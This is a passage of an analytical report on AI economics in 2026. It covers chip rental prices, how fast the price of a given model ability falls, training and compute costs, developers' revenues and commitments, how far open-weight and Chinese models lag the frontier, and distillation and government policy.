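Older chips also became more expensive, though by less. CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026) reported in June that a one-year lease on an H100 had gone from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. The oldest chips became cheaper. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which compares posted prices from 75 providers, finds that the median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for the newest group rose from $2.12 to $5.45. Some of that increase comes from a change in the mix, because three of the four chips in the newest group, including the B200, were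 not yet available to rent in October 2024.

Spot and list prices also exaggerate what large customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Tunguz compares the B200's spot price of $8.77 an hour with the $5.27 that SpaceX had negotiated with a customer and the $2.44 that it actually earned. The comparison is rough because SpaceX may not have rented out the same mix of chips. A developer with a long contract from 2025 may have paid little of the increase, whereas a start-up that needed chips in October paid all of it. Some indexes are designed to cover both kinds of customer. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from large clouds, smaller providers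 and marketplaces, which its analysts combine with surveys of contract prices.

Demand is the best-documented cause. SemiAnalysis points to the growing use of open-weight models and of inference generally. CFi.CN adds AI agents, which use far more compute than chatbots because they work through many steps on their own. It also reports waits of 12 to 15 months for an order of 1,000 GPUs. Tunguz noticed that every major model release since September 2025 had come just before or together with a jump in the B200's rent. The pattern suggests a link, but companies released so many models in those months that some overlap was inevitable.

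Supply costs rose at the same time. Memory makes up a growing share of the cost of a chip, and Nebius raised its charge for ordinary computer memory by 41 percent, more than for any of its GPUs. Electricity shortages probably matter more than electricity prices. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even a large rise in electricity bills would therefore add little to the rent of a chip, but a year's wait for a grid connection keeps tens of thousands of chips off the market.

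### The price of a given ability

Most AI users never rent a chip and care instead about the lowest price of a good enough answer. Researchers measure this price by choosing a test and a score, then finding the lowest cost of reaching that score with any model on sale at different dates.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model could reach 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report on the same work, found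 that the prices of electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell so quickly.

Gundlach and colleagues used a different method and found a slower fall. They recovered old prices from archived web pages and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a test. This gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted an equation of the form

log(cost) = *a* + *b* × (score) + *c* × (time),

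in which *c* shows how fast the cost changes for models with the same score. (They first transformed the score so that going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55.) In their main results they kept only the best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on AIME, a mathematics test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming, the central estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and the margin of error includes a price increase.

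*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the slowest fall in prices, using an index of the kind that statistical agencies use for computers. Individual models' list prices fell by only about 7 percent a year, because companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Buyers gain mainly when a better model arrives at a similar price, so Zhu also estimated each model's ability from thousands of test scores and calculated how the price of a token changed at equal ability. That price fell by about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 percent.

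A 40 percent fall divides the price by 1.7 in a year, rather than by 13. The estimates differ so much mainly because these studies measure the prices of different things.

- Roodman and Bye count the cost of answering a question, and Zhu counts the cost of a token. A newer model may need far fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a score of about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took one OpenAI model 43 million tokens in April 2025 and another 5 million in December. The total cost fell roughly threefold. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, each token must have become nearly three times as expensive.
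- Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest option at each moment, whereas Zhu's index covers all the models on sale. Many customers don't switch to the cheapest model as soon as it appears.
- Newly reached abilities become cheaper much faster than old ones. In the data of Roodman and Bye, the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.
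- The period matters. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when companies released cheap new models. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall at all.

All of these studies depend on test scores, which can overstate the ability of cheap models. Some developers train on material that contains the test questions, and small models distilled from large ones tend to do better on tests than in practice. Zhu found signs consistent with the first problem in six of the ten tests used to keep the ability scale consistent. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated fall in price, in one version of the calculation from 59 to about 32 percent a year. The price estimate changed more because it also depends on the size of the differences in ability between models.

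The fall in the lowest price matters more for the pace of competition than the fall in the average price, because a rival or a new customer can choose the cheapest model. Roughly 5- to 13-fold a year is therefore a reasonable summary of how fast an existing AI ability gets cheaper, but the figure does not apply to companies' total spending on AI.

### Why a harder task can still cost more

The best models can cost more to use even as the price of each ability falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models had become bigger and, above all, reasoned at greater length before answering. Customers pay for the tokens used in that reasoning too. If a simple question takes 1,000 tokens and a difficult programming job takes a million, the job costs a thousand times as much at the same price per token.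 In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Some of the progress on tests therefore reflects higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores improved only about half as fast. On the mathematics and programming tests, rising cost explained much less of the improvement.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this makes recent progress a lasting economic burden, because a developer pays for training once but for inference with every use. Epoch AI replies that the burden is real but temporary. Suppose rebuilding a complicated piece of software costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. By then, developers will be selling AI that can do harder tasks, at a new high price.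 The reply seems right about any given task, but Ord's worry remains reasonable for a company that always needs the newest abilities.

Waiting can therefore save a customer a lot of money. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. A developer trying to stay in front can't wait, so it pays the high initial price at every step, while its followers pay less for the same ability a few months later.

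### Better chips, better methods and thinner margins

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same ability with less compute, and it comes from many separate improvements. Developers distil large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. They also get more tokens out of each chip, for instance by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model checks in a single step. They also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

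To separate these gains from cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They estimated algorithmic progress by dividing the fall in price for open-weight models by 1.43, the yearly improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives a rough idea of how much of the overall fall came from shrinking profit margins.

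| Test | Total fall in a year | Cheaper hardware | Algorithmic progress | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 1.43 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 1.43 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The three factors multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. Algorithmic progress is the largest factor in both rows, and hardware contributes little. But the margins of error are wide, and the factor for algorithmic progress on the science test ranges from about 1.5 to 7. The result also applies only to the best-value models. When the calculation includes every open-weight model, there is no measured algorithmic progress on the science test, so many of the models on sale don't benefit from better methods.

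Other estimates of algorithmic progress are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares three of them. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Gundlach and colleagues arrived at about threefold a year, and Amodei guessed in 2025 that it was about fourfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a guess and the other two measure different things. Epoch AI measured training, while Gundlach and colleagues measured inference. A method that saves compute in one can even use more in the other. For example, a developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that running it afterwards takes less compute.

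### What rising rents imply

If rents rose while the price of an ability fell, the number of GPU-hours behind each answer must have fallen even faster. Leaving profit aside,

price of an ability = rent of a GPU-hour × GPU-hours needed.

Suppose a job costs $13 on chips that rent for $2.50 an hour, so it takes 5.2 GPU-hours. A year later, the job's price has fallen 13-fold to $1, and the rent has risen 2.2-fold to $5.50 an hour. The job now takes 0.18 GPU-hours, about one twenty-ninth as many (13 × 2.2 = 28.6). The 2.2-fold rise is a middling assumption for the B200. CFi.CN reported a 1.9-fold increase by June, and the Ornn index rose 3.8-fold from March to October. If rent had instead risen 17 percent, as Nebius's price for the H100 did, the GPU-hours needed would have fallen only about 15-fold.

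The example combines different periods. The 13-fold fall is an average over several years, while rents rose in 2026, when Zhu's index of token prices had stopped falling. Higher rents may have been raising the prices customers pay, but nobody has shown this.

The 29-fold estimate also assumes that profit margins stayed the same. If they shrank by a factor of 2.5, as the mathematics row in the table implies, the hours needed fell about 11-fold instead. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, raised the related objection that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so low prices are partly a subsidy. Many providers also pay contract rents that rose much less than the spot price. The 29-fold figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the technical gain. If the provider has moved to newer chips, that gain includes their extra speed as well as better methods.

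### The cost of training a frontier model

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but anyone can estimate the compute portion from the number of operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer uses 40 percent of that capacity, each GPU-hour yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ operations, so training it again on H100s would need about 208,000 GPU-hours. At October's transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $570,000. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need 69 million GPU-hours, or about $190 million. With 100,000 chips, that run would last 29 days.

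Matching an old model gets cheaper every year because the compute needed for a fixed level of ability keeps falling. Frontier models have not become cheaper to train, since developers tend to put the savings into larger runs. If better methods make training three times as efficient and a developer uses ten times as much compute, the new model is far more capable and also far more expensive.

Reinforcement learning, the newer kind of training on problems with checkable solutions, may make this worse. Ord looked at charts OpenAI published for its o1 model. A hundred times more inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 percent, but a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. He calculated that OpenAI would have needed 10,000 times as much of this training to match the extra inference. Epoch AI replies that the charts have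 few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that researchers have probably found much more efficient methods since. It's difficult to say who is right with so little public data.

A calculation from GPU-hours also leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments, data and salaries, which together can cost more than the final run. Total spending gives an upper limit. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The hypothetical $190 million run would be about 2 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest would have to cover research, other models and running Claude for customers, and the published totals don't show how much went to each.

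## How lower prices bring more users, more investment and more rivals

Falling AI prices help both the leading developers and their followers. The leaders gain customers, whose payments buy compute for the next model. The followers can match last year's best models cheaply and sell theirs for less, which pushes the leaders to build better ones. Either process can stall, and whether the leaders pull away depends largely on which process is faster.

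### Why bills can rise as prices fall

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes the leaders' growth as a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute makes better AI. A lower price speeds up the loop only if it raises customers' total spending. If the price of a task halves, for example, customers must buy more than twice as many tasks.

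Suppose a company would pay up to $10 to have AI check a contract, $1 to have it process an invoice, and 10 cents to have it sort an email. The company uses AI for any of these tasks when the price is below the most it would pay.

| Price per task | What the company gives to AI | Tasks a month | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | Contracts | 1,000 | $5,000 |
| $0.50 | Contracts and invoices | 21,000 | $10,500 |
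| $0.05 | Contracts, invoices and emails | 121,000 | $6,050 |

After the first price cut, the company buys 21 times as many tasks at a tenth of the price, so its bill roughly doubles. After the second cut, the number of tasks grows less than sixfold, so the bill falls.

Economists call the first effect the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI, where use has been growing faster than unit costs have been falling. The loop would break if customers ran out of work to give AI, as the company does in the last row. Developers have avoided this so far partly by making AI capable of new work. Once an agent can do a day's programming for $200, the company starts paying for that too, however cheap emails have become.

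### Users, business customers and revenue

In October 2025 Sam Altman said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, said in April 2026 that more than 1,000 of them were each spending at a rate of over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as in February, according to Asianet Newsable.

According to You and Bye, OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined run rate grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in about eight months. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. An analysis cited by The Decoder found that the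 two companies take 89 percent of the revenue among 34 leading AI start-ups.

Comparing the two companies' revenue makes Anthropic's sales look larger relative to OpenAI's than they are. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives.

Lower prices explain only part of this growth. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic also priced that model at a third of the previous Opus model, so it's hard to say how much of the growth came from better ability and how much from the lower price.

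It's also unclear how long the growth will last. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022, then ChatGPT and GPT-4 took it to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and in 2024 its growth slowed to threefold. You and Bye think revenue from coding agents could slow in the same way unless AI becomes good enough for another large category of work. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 143 percent, from $4.73 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter it grew 47 percent, to $16.96 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026).

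The slowdown may have come from a shortage of chips as much as from weaker demand. In April Anthropic was metering its customers' use more strictly on weekdays between 8 am and 2 pm Eastern time, and Google had earlier limited free access to Gemini 3, according to Tech Brew (2026). Palazzolo reports that Anthropic also made subscribers buy extra capacity to use Claude in outside tools such as the agent OpenClaw. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. When supply is short, a price cut adds to the demand that companies cannot meet.

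Some organisations have already reduced their use of AI because tokens cost them too much, according to *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, by the consultancy Forrester.

### How easily customers switch

Changing AI models is technically easy, at least for programmers, because many companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses. A developer that is early may therefore not keep its customers long enough to profit for years. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying the model on 23 October 2026, the day Moonshot put it on sale. He gave his usual software little more than a new web address, an access key and the model's name. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi almost as high, at 55 against 58.

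A business with a large product built around one model has to do more to switch, including retesting its instructions, checking that the new model fails in tolerable ways and often getting approval from its lawyers. Some businesses evidently think this is worth the trouble. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Augusto Marietti, head of the software company Kong, says that use of open-weight models surged over the previous quarter because flagship models are "too expensive". Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, adds that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Neither is neutral, since Kong sells software that routes requests between models and Mozilla campaigns for open source.

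Many customers will probably move only part of their work to open models. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive, automated tasks. An earlier Interconnects overview notes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even as open ones improve. A company could send its invoices to Kimi, an open model, and keep using Claude for its hardest programming.

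Anthropic's rise past OpenAI shows that ChatGPT's early start did not secure the market. It is weaker evidence that customers switched from OpenAI to Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue tripled in the same year, so Anthropic may have won mostly new spending.

Customers could become less free to leave. Forrester suggests that Anthropic might buy partner companies, build Claude into their products and block other models. According to Interconnects, closed developers may learn to train their models directly on feedback from users, which would turn a large customer base into a technical advantage. Anthropic's extra charge for outside tools already mildly discourages customers from leaving, because it makes Claude cheapest inside Anthropic's own products. But the shortage of chips explains the charge at least as well as a wish to keep customers does. For now, customers can leave fairly easily, so a developer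 has to keep competing to hold its lead.

### What it costs to stay in front

Anthropic filed unusually detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026, before going public. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 percent of its revenue, up from 48 percent the quarter before, according to a news brief from 钛媒体 (TMTPost), *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). The total included $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost far more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that a second-quarter profit turned into an operating loss of $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on those short-term contracts.

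The company's net loss for the quarter was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports a headline loss of almost $42 billion for 2025, five times the loss in 2024. Most of that was probably not money spent on running the business either, because in December 2025 Anthropic was projecting a loss of only $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures used by Epoch AI.

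Anthropic's spending commitments are more serious. EconoTimes reports that the company has promised $895.4 billion in future purchases and leases, and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the $895.4 billion equals more than thirteen years of revenue. The payments are spread over many years, and Anthropic expects to be much larger by the time they fall due, but it would struggle to make them if it stopped growing.

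*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is rising more slowly than Anthropic's, at threefold a year. But OpenAI started from a higher level, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Developers can spend money before they earn it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion of this to a company that exists only to buy Google's AI chips and lease them for five years to Anthropic, whose payments repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of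 the debt. The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's backing receives 5.75 percent interest. Those who lent the other $4.5 billion receive 8.5 percent, but they lack that backing and have a lower claim on the chips.

The rest of the debt pays for data centres, and Google protects those lenders against part of their losses. Google's Gemini models compete with Claude, but Google profits when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, so it has reasons to want Anthropic to grow.

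The companies that own most of the data centres invest the most. Tom's Hardware puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, a Fortune article from October 2026, gives their plans for 2026.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
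| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |

The four plans add up to as much as $740 billion, 80 percent more than the year before. In June Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by these companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow or use their reserves. The money also pays for much besides frontier models, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses.

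### Fear of falling behind, or demand

Some executives say openly that they fear spending too little. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was much greater than the risk of overinvesting. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was a bigger risk for Meta.

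There is also plenty of evidence of demand. Chip rents rose through 2026, and developers rationed their products. *Anthropic’s Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a report that every server Anthropic switches on sooner "could be wildly profitable".

Anthropic's experience is the best test of the two explanations. In December 2025 Amodei complained that some players were taking too much risk, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. In April, Axios reported that investors admired this discipline and were losing interest in OpenAI's shares. But Anthropic had underestimated real demand, and when demand exceeded its supply, it had to buy compute at short notice for a premium. Kim concludes in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Altman was probably right to buy so much. OpenAI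 had an interest in that conclusion because it was using the comparison to win over investors, but Anthropic's accounts for the third quarter support it.

Fear of losing customers to rivals can add to the effect of demand on investment, because companies have to order data centres long before they know how much compute customers will want. Suppose a company makes $3 on each GPU-hour it sells and loses $1 on each hour that a chip stands idle. If the chance of needing one more chip is *p*, the chip is worth ordering when 3*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one quarter. Now suppose that a customer who finds no capacity goes to a rival and stays there, so that each missing hour costs the company $9 in present and future business. The chip is then worth ordering when *p* is above one tenth, because 9*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*, so the company orders more chips than it would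 without a rival, even if its demand forecast is the same.

Demand seems to explain the capacity already in use. It can't fully explain contracts worth $895 billion, since many of the customers who would have to pay for them don't exist yet. Those contracts depend on a forecast of demand, and the fear of losing customers to a rival makes companies more willing to act on an optimistic one. Fear probably matters most at Meta, which has fewer outside customers waiting for its chips because it has never had a cloud business on the scale of the other three.

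### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates of how far a follower is behind are based on when a leading model first reached the score of the follower's best model. Raschka does this with the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Two other estimates, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), cover only cybersecurity.

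| Followers | Ability | Date or period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Ergo) | General | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models | General | Average, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | General | Average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
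| Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Some of the differences depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. If followers released a model every 90 days, each 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 to 154 days before each new release and average 109. An average over several months is therefore higher than a figure from release day. The average for Chinese models also goes back to 2023 and includes a period when the gap reached 14 months.

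The size of the gap also depends on the test. In the spring of 2026 the leading closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on long hacking tasks, so followers had more catching up to do in hacking than in other fields. Barry's figure also dates from a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest. Anthropic's model dates from June and Moonshot's from October, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

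Followers lag less on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Scores on public tests can overstate ability, so the general indexes may make followers look somewhat closer to the leaders than they are.

A single release can change how far open-source AI appears to lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. Raschka puts R1, which DeepSeek published a month later, only 130 days (about four months) behind. The two estimates use different indexes, but R1 was also a real advance because it could reason at length before answering.

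All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier, which depends on the follower's future speed. The distinction becomes important if progress accelerates. The four-month lag reported by Epoch AI corresponded to 8 points on its index. If the leaders started to gain 8 points every two months, a follower still 8 points behind would soon count as only two months behind, even though it was no closer in ability.

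### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how followers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. Followers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. To close the gap, a technique has to help followers more than leaders. If leaders with 100 units of compute and followers with 10 both become three times as efficient, they have the equivalent of 300 and 30, so the leaders still have ten times as much.

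A shortage of compute does push followers to invent. DeepSeek found a way to compress what a model keeps in memory about earlier text. It also developed a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need to train a second model to judge them. But testing ideas takes compute too, and some methods save more in large models than in small ones. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, typically around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to innovate faster than leaders.

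Copying is a more promising way to catch up. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked, and several developers had their own version within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute used for o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. But a follower that learns a method on the day it is released may need three months for a training run, while the leader keeps improving. The leaders can also read what followers publish, so open-weight developers give away some of their advantage.

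Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, most clearly helps developers that are behind. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's abilities on to a series of smaller Qwen models.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Mathematics (AIME) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
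| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest lost more than half. Distilling R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens of its output, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a follower several times as efficient across a broad range of abilities, though probably not ten times. Distilled models tend to be weaker on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and learning to reason in many settings still takes large amounts of trial and error.

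The leading companies object strongly to distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract how it reasons. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its success. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper-style column, relays the company's claim that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture.

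The column also reports that Chinese developers released no notable flagship model for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Critics took the gap as proof that these developers had depended on copying, but then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. The release is good evidence that Chinese developers can advance without easy access to Claude. It doesn't show how much distillation helped, because Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or found a way around the defences.

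### What scarce compute still prevents

None of these techniques gives a follower more chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Export controls keep Chinese companies from closing this gap simply by buying more chips.

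With less compute, a developer can run fewer experiments and train fewer large models. It also can't serve as many customers, so it misses out on the revenue and investment that finance the leaders. A cheap model that matches the best from a few months earlier may still earn little if its developer lacks the chips to run it. Other companies can host an open-weight model, but then they collect much of the revenue.

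In April 2026 Epoch AI expected that the gap between American and Chinese developers would not narrow much for two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, had said it might be widening. Moonshot has since done better than this would suggest. Its Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and K3.1 Pro only 64. But a developer can release one strong model and still be seriously short of chips. The shortage would also matter more if AI took over more of AI research, because the leaders could then run many more automated researchers.

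### What a short lead does to the leader

A leader whose rivals catch up quickly has less time to recover its costs. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and earns a profit of $500 million a month until rivals match it, and $100 million a month after that. With a six-month lead, the developer earns $3 billion before its rivals catch up. With a three-month lead, it earns $1.5 billion and needs another five months at the lower rate to break even.

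The developer can respond by cutting prices or releasing a better model. OpenAI already sells a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at the same price as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic advanced the frontier again with Claude Fable 5.2 within six weeks of Kimi's release.

Open models have nearly caught up with closed ones before. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a combined measure that Cloutier and colleagues calculate from four tests. But OpenAI had already released o1, so open models had to catch up again, this time on reasoning. Interconnects describes open models as perpetually catching up, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

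A leader can also keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers, which makes it harder for rivals to distill. This protects its technical lead but gives up sales, so it suits a company whose priority is reaching superintelligence first better than one that needs revenue to pay for its chips.

If followers caught up within weeks, investors might stop funding frontier models because nobody could earn back the cost. There is no sign of this in 2026 revenue. The pressure on prices could also ease if companies stopped publishing their models' weights. Baidu began publishing its weights after DeepSeek's success, but Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and Meta has changed its mind more than once. If the best Chinese developers closed their models, other companies could no longer host them and compete on price, even if the models stayed as close to the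 frontier as they are now.

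## How governments drive the competition

Governments partly determine how quickly a follower catches up. Chip exports need licences, data centres need permits and grid connections, and ministries and armies are large customers. Officials can use these powers to help their own companies or hold back foreign ones.

| Tool | Effect on a rival's pace | Effect on the state's own companies |
|---|---|---|
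| Subsidies and government purchases | Little direct effect, though the rival state may match them | Lower costs or assured sales, often with conditions |
| Faster permits and more power for data centres | No direct effect | New chips start work sooner |
| Export controls | Slower, until the rival finds substitutes | Chipmakers lose sales, but developers face less competition for scarce chips |
| Limits on investment | Less foreign money and expertise | Investors miss profitable deals |
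| Promotion of national technology abroad | Fewer foreign customers | More sales, if the government approves them |

Subsidies have the most effect where investors see too much risk or too slow a return, as in chip factories. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories, and China's third national chip fund, created in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Both sums are much smaller than the $740 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026, so subsidies matter much less to a leading American developer. Such a company is more likely to be short of time than money, so it gains more from a faster permit or grid connection.

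Investment limits are meant to restrict both money and the advice and contacts that come with it. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from investing in Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Investors must report deals involving systems above 10²³, a level that GPT-3 passed in 2020. The effect is probably modest because Chinese developers have other sources of money. Zhipu and MiniMax, for example, both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

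### The American action plan after a year

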